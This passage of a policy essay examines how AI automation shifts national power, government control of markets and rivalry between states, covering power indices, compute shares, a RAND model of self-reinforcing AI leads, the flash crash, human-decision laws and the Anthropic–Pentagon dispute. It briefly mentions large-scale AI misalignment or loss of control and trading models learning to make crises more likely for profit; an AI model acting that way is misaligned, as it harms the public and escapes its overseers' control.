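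Tabarrok's figures on the cost of compensating workers are another reason for optimism, since even a fairly selfish elite might agree to pay so small a share of a booming economy. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would reduce the harm, but they doubt that people can rely for long on an arrangement that gives them no power. Rivalry with other countries could also make a government reluctant to spend money on people who add nothing to its strength. They expect incentives to prevail in the long run, though they accept that cultures and institutions also matter and change slowly.

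Election results also need people to enforce them. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, the result stands because officials count the votes honestly, judges rule against him and soldiers ignore his orders. We can learn little from oil states about what would happen without these people, because even the richest oil states still employ them. Automating the army and the civil service is therefore probably a greater danger to democracy than the loss of income tax. A country funded entirely by taxes from AI companies would still have people who could refuse to keep a defeated president in power, as long as people still staffed its courts, army and election offices.

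## How national power changes when output no longer depends on workers

Governments have also needed people in order to compete with other governments. A state with many productive workers can pay for more warships, scientists and foreign aid than its rivals, so even a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects had a reason to keep them healthy and teach them to read. If AI does the work, a country's strength depends much less on its people, and countries whose main advantage is a large or cheap workforce have the most to lose.

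### Why people count in measures of power

Political scientists often measure power by adding up a country's resources. The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. Three of these are counts of people. GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, depends on the number of people less directly, since it equals the number of workers times average output per worker.

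Both are gross measures, so they don't subtract what a country has to spend on itself, as The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* explains. Beckley (2018) argues in *The power of nations* that they therefore exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries such as China and India. The Libertarian Institute's *A Bigger Military Doesn’t Mean a Stronger Military* quotes his example of a billion peasants, who produce an immense amount but consume most of it themselves, leaving little to pay for an army.

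Beckley would instead subtract each country's liabilities from its assets. Few countries have the data for a full balance sheet, so he multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a shortcut. GDP per person is also a rough guide to military efficiency, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his later book. Beckley finds that net measures predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross ones. *Economic capability 2035* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the formula to forecasts for 2035, though the result makes up only 0.83% of the institute's overall power index.

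Suppose two countries each produce $5 trillion a year, one with 100 million people and the other with a billion. Their GDPs are equal, but Beckley's formula makes the smaller country ten times as powerful, because its people produce $50,000 each instead of $5,000. The formula can also be written as

GDP² / population.

In an economy that runs on labour, doubling the number of equally productive people doubles GDP and therefore the national power score. If machines produced everything, doubling the population would leave GDP unchanged and halve the score, because the extra people would add costs but no output.

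Nobody knows how well Beckley's formula would predict disputes between automated economies, because he tested it on two centuries in which every economy needed workers. It also doesn't subtract the upkeep of machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, more than half of output goes into replacing and adding capital once machines can do every task, and a government can't spend that money on a fleet without slowing growth. But any net measure would also subtract the cost of supporting people who don't work, which supports Drago and Laine's fear that rivalry could make governments reluctant to spend money on them.

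### Compute, electricity and capital

The closest substitute for a large workforce is a large stock of compute, with electricity to run it and capital to build more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By the estimates of the human brain's computing power that Restrepo cites, all this compute matches between 17,000 and 1.7 million brains, at most a small country's workforce. At the same growth rate, it would match eight billion brains in roughly 7 to 11 years. The comparison with brains is crude, and that much growth would need a vast amount of new electricity, but a large population may not remain an advantage for long.

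Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in May 2025 the country had about three quarters of global GPU cluster performance (the combined speed of large groups of AI chips). China had 15%, and Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. These figures are rough because the database covers only 10–20% of the global total, according to the dashboard *US vs China*. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. A chart by the writer Poleg, with data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the most advanced models.

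Other countries would have to spend a great deal to catch up. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated in June that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute that year, about 2% of US GDP, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's AI data centres will have a combined capacity of about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, more than a third of it in France.

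A country can have data centres on its soil without controlling them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one of them builds a data centre in Norway, the Norwegian government can tax it, inspect it and in an emergency cut off its electricity, but the company decides what the chips do. These American companies in turn depend on a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. This gives Taiwan far more leverage over the world economy than its population of 23 million would suggest.

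### Which countries gain and which lose

Populous countries could lose their economic advantage if AI replaces workers. Suppose one country has 500 million workers and another has 50 million equally productive ones, so the larger produces ten times as much. If each adds enough AI to do the work of a billion people, the larger produces only 1.4 times as much. If the smaller country is richer and adds twice as much AI as the larger one, it produces more. But as long as AI complements workers instead of replacing them, a large population may be a greater advantage than before.

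Countries that export cheaply made goods could lose factories long before robots cost less than their workers. Suppose a sewing job pays $40,000 a year in Ohio and $3,000 in Bangladesh, and a robot can do it for $8,000. No factory in Bangladesh would buy the robot. But a company that sells coats in Ohio used to save $37,000 a year on each job by having the coats sewn in Bangladesh. Now that it could use the robot in Ohio, it saves only $5,000. If shipping, tariffs and delays cost more than that, the company will make its coats in Ohio. Bangladesh then loses export income, and poorer countries lose a route that South Korea and China took out of poverty.

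Ageing countries have more to gain, at least at first. When a fifth of a country's workers retire and nobody replaces them, machines can fill the vacancies without putting anyone out of work, and the extra output helps to pay for pensions. According to The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation*, China's government is speeding up automation in manufacturing, logistics, elder care and public administration, where it expects a shortage of workers. But it has held back robotaxis, partly because millions of people drive for a living. Youth unemployment is also rising in China, so an ageing country can still have too few jobs for its young people.

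Countries with cheap energy or plenty of capital could do well even if they have few people. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to lead in some part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent. He doubts that most can become independent of the United States and China if leading models continue to need enormous amounts of money and compute. The Council on Foreign Relations, where he works, is more hopeful about the economic gains. It argues that the United States and China won't necessarily benefit most, because a country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change matter too.

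### When a lead feeds on itself

An early lead in AI could fade as other countries catch up, or grow until they no longer can. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that a country with a growing lead could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models this possibility mathematically.

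The model compares a leader with a follower, which can be countries or alliances. It tracks a technology gap, x, which is how much better the leader's AI is, and a deployment gap, z, which is how much more widely the leader's economy uses it. There is also a hardware gap, h, in the chips and power available to run AI. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.2 means that the leader is about 22% ahead. When hardware is plentiful and neither side has any outside advantage,

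yearly change in x = λx × x + β × z

yearly change in z = ρ × x + λz × z.

The two λs describe what a gap does by itself. If λx is negative, the technology gap shrinks because the follower copies ideas and does its own research. If λz is negative, the deployment gap shrinks as the follower adopts AI too. The other two numbers link the gaps. β is how much wider use improves the technology, for instance by showing developers where it fails, and ρ is how much better technology leads to wider use. As long as both λs are negative, a lead grows if

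βρ > λxλz.

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. The lead grows if β and ρ are 0.3 each (product 0.09) and fades if they are 0.1 each (product 0.01). If the leader starts with gaps of 0.2 in both technology and deployment, its income per person is about 1.5 times the follower's, provided capital adjusts quickly. With β and ρ at 0.3, both gaps grow by about 10% a year, and after 20 years the leader's income per person is 19 times the follower's. With β and ρ at 0.1, its income advantage shrinks to about 6% over the same period.

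A shortage of chips or electricity seems to help the follower, because the leader can't use its AI more widely until it builds more. But the leader also has more money to build with. When capital adjusts quickly and hardware is scarce, the model's condition for a growing lead becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ),

where μ is how strongly a lead in income speeds up the growth of the hardware gap, and λh is negative if that gap tends to shrink by itself. With β at 0.3 and both λs at −0.2, μ must be above 0.08. Sytsma loosely equates μ with the share of GDP that a country puts into AI hardware, which makes the threshold about 8%. That is around four times what the biggest American technology companies are spending on compute this year.

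### Four thousand simulations

Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random 4,000 times and simulated 20 years each time. The runs cover eight cases, which differ in how long the leader's head start lasts and how quickly investment follows higher productivity. In most cases the lead fades in about 20% of runs, and in no case does it fade in more than 24%. The leader becomes a hundred times as rich per person as the follower in 39% to 62% of runs.

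| Leader's head start | Hundredfold gap if capital adjusts quickly | Hundredfold gap if capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead tends to grow slowly, and after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer. Population still affects total income even in the extreme runs, because the hundredfold figure is for income per person. A follower with four times as many people as the leader would have a twenty-fifth of the leader's total income.

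Nearly all of the hundredfold gaps come from self-improving AI. Of the 2,024 runs that reach such a gap, 1,942 (96%) have a positive λx, which means that a lead in technology makes itself bigger, as it might if better AI did better research on AI. Another 80 runs reach the gap through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the loop between use and technology.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He sampled λx evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, which made it positive in about five eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. About 78% of those reach a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the 1,500 or so runs without self-improvement. Someone who thinks λx has a one in ten chance of being positive would get an overall figure of about 13% from the same runs, while someone who puts the chance at nine in ten would get about 70%. These figures also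 depend on the ranges for β and ρ, which run from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them.

Self-improving AI can make λx positive only if the leader stops its rivals from copying the improvements. To get the upper limit of 0.5, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the extra speed from automated research would remain as a lasting lead after rivals had copied what they could. If rivals could copy everything within months, self-improvement would speed up both sides and the gap might still close.

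Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, research and investment prevent a hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme runs without self-improvement, but in only 12% of those with it. Limiting where the leader can sell and deploy its AI prevents the gap in 19% and 1% of these runs, respectively. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would probably struggle to impose such restrictions. In today's American chip controls, the leader is restricting the follower. Sytsma also found that acting earlier generally works better than acting more forcefully later.

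The model probably exaggerates how far the gaps can grow. Its λs stay the same however large the gap becomes, even though a follower far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if followers far behind had a stronger tendency to catch up, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods. A follower that bought cheap products from the leader would be better off than the gap suggests, though perhaps more dependent on the leader.

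The model's most important assumption for the question of human influence is that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. The model can therefore show which side gets ahead, but not whether people govern that side. A country could become a hundred times as rich as its rival while a few owners, or managers they barely supervise, decide what its economy produces.

### How quickly rivals catch up

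Earlier technologies usually spread, and many economists expect AI to do the same. Foreign policy experts are deeply divided. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* surveyed more than 350 of them in 2026, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expected only two or three. Only 10% chose an answer near the middle.

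Chinese developers' progress is good evidence that the technology spreads. *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, although that comparison leaves out the Chinese state's heavy spending. The performance gap comes from a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers, so it may understate differences on long and difficult tasks.

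But a country that copies a model still needs data centres to run it. Suppose an American and a Chinese company have AI models that are equally good at engineering, and the United States has five times as much compute, as Epoch AI's shares imply. The United States can then run five times as many of these AI engineers. In Sytsma's terms, the hardware gap remains after the technology gap has closed. Optimists about diffusion are probably right that no country can keep the best models to itself for long, but this matters less if a country's output depends on how many copies it can run rather than how many workers it has.

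A country can also lead in AI and still gain less from it than its rivals. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon, won by the country with the largest benefits after subtracting losses from accidents. Suppose AI adds $100 billion a year to each of two economies, but accidents cost the early adopter $40 billion a year and a more careful country $10 billion. Even if the careful country starts five years later, its total gain catches up 15 years after the early adopter began. It catches up because the yearly gains in this example stay constant. If the early adopter reinvested its gains and AI improved itself, a five-year lead could be too large to close.

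### Turning AI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI wouldn't automatically make the United States or China dominant. The country would still have to use AGI to gain wealth, military strength or influence, which requires AGI to do specific valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, an AI might design an excellent submarine in a week, but the navy would still wait eight years for it if the shipyard needed that long to build one.

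CNAS describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power. Faster growth would give a country more to spend, and control over the global information environment would help it influence what people in other countries see and believe. AGI could also provide new military capabilities. But OpenAI writes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than specific weapons have.

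The other two mechanisms can easily weaken the leading country. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which Sytsma's model leaves out. It could harm the country that uses AI most widely before it harms anyone else. The other is political. If AI puts millions of people out of work and the government doesn't help them, the country may become too divided to keep up an expensive foreign policy.

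The Ideas Letter credits welfare states with much of the West's success against the Soviet Union, because they let societies absorb industrial change without constant crisis. Today the United States leads in technology but does little to cushion workers against such change. Europe spends 19.2% of GDP on social protection but earns less from AI, and China slows or speeds automation by decree. The argument is plausible, but the Cold War is weak evidence for it, since Western countries were also far more productive than the Soviet Union.

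Sytsma's model can account for part of CNAS's objection. If countries struggle to put better AI to use, ρ is small. With β at 0.3 and both λs at −0.2, a lead grows only if ρ is above about 0.13, so slow adoption in shipyards and hospitals could be enough to keep it from growing. But the model also assumes that better technology raises income directly, even if the economy uses AI no more widely than before. When λx is positive, the income gap would therefore grow even if ρ were zero. CNAS gives good reason to doubt that direct effect, and most of the hundredfold gaps depend on it.

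CNAS says its report is based on informed speculation, so it doesn't estimate how hard the conversion would be. It describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing that may never become the main one, and doesn't assume that China is racing for AGI the way Silicon Valley is. If China puts more effort into using ordinary AI in factories and offices, it could have worse models than the United States and still get more economic output from them.

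### Depending on another country's AI

A country that can't build its own AI can rent it from a foreign company, but that company then gains the influence that workers had because their work was needed. A hospital's radiologists can go on strike, but they live nearby, vote in the country's elections and want the hospital to survive. If the hospital replaces them with a foreign AI service, the provider can cut off the service from abroad, and the provider's government may be able to order it to do so.

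Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or the rules for online content. Portugal, which already loses revenue when companies record their profits abroad, would have to consider this risk before taxing the AI its furniture makers use. The threat becomes more serious as a country uses AI for more of its essential work and has fewer trained people who could take that work over again.

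Even Europe may be in this position. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reports that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It warns that European countries may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. More data centres in Europe would help only partly if American companies owned them and used them to run American models.

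Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more independence. Many of the best are Chinese. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' strategy of competing on more than raw capability to industry constraints and government policy. A Portuguese hospital with a downloaded model and its own computers could keep working if a foreign developer withdrew its service, but it would still depend on others for chips and, before long, for a newer model.

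Even the United States, the leading country in AI, could come to depend on foreign models. Chinese developers let anyone download their open models and charge low prices for access to them, so American companies that want to save money have a reason to build products on them.

Suppose a delivery company in Ohio runs a Chinese AI model on its own computers. It takes on some risk, since the model can contain flaws or political biases that its users don't notice. But Beijing can't switch the model off, so China has less leverage over the delivery company than an American company has over a customer that rents its AI. The delivery company depends on China mostly for future versions. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their models, American companies could keep using the old ones while they looked for a replacement.

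A country could also limit its dependence by using AI only to assist its own workers. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimates that giving up autonomous AI through 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* lists both national decline from adopting AI too slowly and people losing their role in decisions from adopting too much of it. A government that slows adoption to keep people in charge may therefore have to buy AI from a country that adopted it faster.

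## What control governments keep over automated markets, and how rivalry weakens it

Even a country that buys its AI abroad can regulate how businesses use it at home. Most of the tools for this are older than AI, and they work partly because people borrow money, need jobs and fear prison. Some would work just as well on machines, but others would be much less effective.

### Interest rates when machines do the work

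When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowing costs more. Families put off buying homes, firms put off expanding and employers hire fewer people, so wages and prices rise more slowly. If wages became a small part of income, the central bank would have less influence over household spending and depend more on its influence over investment.

A central bank that raised interest rates to cool an AI boom could stop a lot of house building before it stopped many data centres. Suppose a data centre earns 30% a year on what it cost to build, and a block of flats earns 5%. If the interest rate rises from 4% to 6%, the flats no longer earn enough to cover the interest on their loan, but the data centre still earns five times the interest on its own. The central bank could raise rates much further, but that would hurt households with mortgages first.

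Cutting interest rates could also fail to bring jobs back. For example, a machine that costs $300,000 and loses a tenth of its value each year costs its owner $48,000 a year at 6% interest and $36,000 at 2%. An employer who could use it to replace a worker paid $40,000 a year would keep the worker at the higher rate and buy the machine at the lower one. Cheaper loans also raise spending, which creates jobs elsewhere, so a cut still helps as long as people have other work to move to. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in February 2026 that ordinary monetary policy may be unable to cure unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation.

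### Supervising banks that use agents

Financial supervisors control banks largely by deciding who may run them and by fining or banning managers who take reckless risks. An AI agent has no career to lose, so these penalties can only deter its manager, who may be reading only one loan file in ten. The Dutch regulator AFM's position is that firms stay fully accountable for their systems. This ensures that somebody can be punished, but it doesn't give that person any more real authority over the software.

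Supervisors also benefit when bankers disagree. Suppose each of ten banks has a one in twenty chance of selling its bonds on a bad day. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell is about one in ten trillion, but if they all follow the same model, it is one in twenty. Human bankers also copy each other, so the real chance for them is higher than the first figure. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, raised this concern in April 2025. It also warned that trading models might learn to make crises more likely because they profit from them, without anyone intending it.

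Other rules don't depend on who makes the decisions. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money whether a person or a program approved the loans. Supervisors can also test software in ways they can't test people, such as by running a trading agent through a thousand simulated crashes. In January 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI, and criticised them for waiting to see what happened.

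There still seems to be time to do this, since firms in ESMA's survey described only 5% of their AI uses as highly autonomous. But markets had a serious accident with simple automation long before AI agents, and regulators learned a lot from it.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash together and published their findings that September.

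A fund company wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, such a program sells 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even if no new investor wants to buy. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

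At 2:45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The prices of individual shares kept swinging wildly for some minutes, and a few shares sold for a penny. Many firms' systems had shut themselves down, and their staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their levels shortly before.

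Regulators then made such pauses routine. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A system introduced in 2013 also blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. New rules halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. The pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them, and investors struggled to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

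The flash crash is good evidence that governments can regain control of markets that are too fast for people to follow. Regulators didn't have to understand every program to do this, and they needed almost five months to explain what had happened. In 2015, American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders.

But share trading is unusually easy to stop. It passes through a small number of exchanges that regulators already license, and hardly anyone suffers if it stops for five minutes. The exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards. Pausing the agents that run a country's hospitals or power grid could do more damage than leaving them running, and the harm from a missed operation can't be undone in the same way. A pause also helps less if organisations have dismissed the staff who would know what to do during it.

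### Prices and permits

American and European competition law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, and investigators usually prove an agreement by finding emails, meetings or witnesses. When two programs separately learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to find.

Governments can instead regulate how sellers behave. Since 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. In the earlier example with two petrol stations, undercutting is profitable only if the rival takes more than five days to respond, so the rule would have to hold prices for longer than that to make price cuts attractive. The economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that stations in Perth learned to coordinate under the 24-hour rule. Blocking mergers may protect buyers better, because it keeps more sellers in the market and doesn't require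 proof that anybody meant to collude.

Licences are among a government's strongest tools because it can withdraw them from a machine as easily as from a person. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and within days Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. A permit to connect a data centre to the grid gives a government similar power, at least until so much else depends on the data centre that nobody will risk switching it off.

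### Laws that require a person

Governments can also require a human decision directly, and several large economies already do so in limited cases.

| Law | What it requires | How a business can still automate |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | No purely automated decision with serious effects on a person | With consent, under a contract or where another law allows it, usually with a right to human review |
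| EU AI Act | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | The overseer can accept every recommendation |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person affected can contest an automated decision and ask for human review | Most automated decisions are legal if the business offers these rights |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | People can refuse purely automated decisions with a major effect on them | A human can sign off |
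| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Notice of automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and a right to opt out | Offering an appeal to a human can replace the opt-out |

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but some states have stricter rules for particular decisions. In California, for example, a health insurer can't use AI alone to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision.

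In December 2023, the European Union's highest court distinguished between formally approving a decision and making it. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, had argued that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. This is a good test because it depends on who or what actually decides, but it is hard to enforce because someone has to find out how much attention the bank's staff pay to anything else.

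Nearly all these rules protect individuals from decisions about them, such as the rejection of a loan or job application. They don't require a person to decide which coats a factory makes, where a mining company invests or how a fund votes its shares. Companies and funds could obey all of them and still leave most decisions about production to machines.

### When the supplier sets the limits

Governments also influence AI as customers, because they can refuse to buy products that don't meet their conditions. The dispute between Anthropic and the American military shows how much power this gives governments, and that they can use it to remove limits on AI as well as impose them.

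Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wanted the company to relax these prohibitions. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic challenged this, and two courts have reached conflicting conclusions.

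In August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and she barred a set of rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She also found that officials had failed to show that Anthropic threatened national security, TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism* reports.

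On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. That law lets an agency exclude technology because of the risk that someone may "sabotage" it, secretly extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. The agency's head must also find that no less drastic measure is reasonably available.

The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on Anthropic's ability to restrict its own product. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had stopped work for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation under way abroad. The majority concluded that the department had good reason to doubt whether Claude would do what it needed.

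The two courts also disagree about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI, and therefore hadn't violated the company's right to free speech.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), says the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also objects that contractors now face more uncertainty, but CCIA is a trade association of technology companies, many of which might want government contracts.

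On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force for now.

### Who depends on whom

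The department's argument has some force, because software that refuses an order mid-operation is equally useless whether its maker announced the restriction or hid it. Many people would also object to a private company deciding what an elected government's army may do. But a published contract term is very different from sabotage, because the buyer can read it and go elsewhere. Few suppliers will insist on any conditions if doing so risks losing all their military business.

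The case also shows that the government depends on its suppliers. The department had already built Claude into its systems when it found it couldn't use the model for everything it wanted. It can drop Anthropic, but unless it develops a leading model itself, it has to buy one from another company, which will also have trained its model to refuse some requests.

The number of suppliers mostly determines how much this dependence matters. A government with five suppliers can reject one that insists on conditions, and the others have a reason to offer better terms. With only one supplier, it has to accept the conditions or do without. Competition between AI companies therefore strengthens governments, but it also makes it harder for any company to keep a restriction that its rivals will drop.

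More government power over AI companies doesn't necessarily mean more influence for ordinary people. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could let a ruler do without loyal soldiers and cooperative officials. In this case, a company's contract restricted their use. If the ruling stands, people who want such restrictions on the military will have to get them from Congress rather than rely on suppliers.

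### Why rivals avoid restraint

Governments may be reluctant to impose such limits on themselves if they think a rival won't. Suppose two countries each choose whether to require a person to make important business decisions. An economy with this requirement grows by 3% a year, and one without it grows by 5%. If only one country has the requirement, then after 20 years its economy is

1.03²⁰ / 1.05²⁰ = 0.68

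times the size of its rival's, or about a third smaller.

Suppose each government values keeping people in charge at 3 points, after subtracting what it loses from slower growth. It gains another 5 points if it has the larger economy, because of the power that brings, and loses 5 if it has the smaller one.

| | Country B requires human decisions | Country B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A requires human decisions** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
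| **Country A doesn't** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better without the requirement whatever B does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if B has it and 0 instead of −2 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both let machines decide and get 0, although each would get 3 if both had the requirement.

Companies face a similar dilemma, but a government can solve it with a law that binds them all, whereas no authority can impose such a law on the United States and China.

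Governments use rivalry as a reason to avoid restricting AI. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026, as part of a package to make European businesses more competitive.

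But governments can resist the pressure of rivalry. China has held back robotaxis to protect drivers' jobs while competing with the United States in AI. The game also assumes that governments want people to stay in charge. A ruler who didn't want this would drop the requirement even without a rival, so rivalry can't explain every decision to let machines take over.

### When restraint pays

The dilemma disappears if requiring human decisions prevents enough costly failures. Suppose the country without the requirement suffers two AI failures in 20 years that human decisions would have prevented, and each permanently destroys a fifth of its output. Its economy ends up 1.7 times its original size, compared with 1.8 times for the country with the requirement. With only one such failure, the country without the requirement still finishes about 18% ahead.

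Requiring human approval works only if the reviewers catch mistakes. In Anthropic's test, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Adding tired reviewers would slow an economy down without making it safer. Requiring careful review of a few decisions might prevent more failures than requiring a signature on all of them.

It would also slow growth less. If the requirement reduced annual growth from 5% to 4.8%, the country's economy would be only 4% smaller than its rival's after 20 years. If the power at stake shrinks in proportion to this gap, and human control is still worth 3 points, each country prefers to keep the requirement whatever its rival does. In this example, that is true as long as the requirement lowers growth by less than about 1.1 percentage points. A government could stay below that threshold by requiring a person to approve a bank's largest loans, but not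 every change to a credit card limit.

Nobody knows the real cost, but the example's two percentage points of growth may be too high. Over 20 years, the lost output would add up to seven times the economy's initial annual GDP, or about 3.6 times if the government discounts the future at 5% a year. Sytsma estimated that giving up autonomous AI altogether through 2045 would cost 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, and reserving only the important decisions for people should cost less. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, so the comparison is rough.

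The countries could also agree to keep the requirement, if each could check that the other complied. Suppose they receive the points in the table every year for 20 years, and each drops the requirement for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheat gains two extra points a year until its rival notices, and then loses three a year. If the rival notices after five years, the cheat has gained 10 points but goes on to lose 45. Cheating would leave a country better off only if its rival took more than 12 years to notice. If an early lead helped a country get further ahead, the rival would have to notice much sooner to deter cheating.

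An agreement between rival countries to have humans make economic decisions would be difficult to verify. A country can count another's missile silos from space, and might estimate its AI compute from its chip imports and electricity use. Finding out whether people or AI systems make its decisions is much harder, because a manager's signature on a loan doesn't show that she read the file. Rivals that want an agreement they can trust might therefore do better to limit compute than to require human decisions, even if human decisions are what they care about.

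### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments have discussed AI this year but have published few details of what they agreed.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, they held the first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement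 in command.

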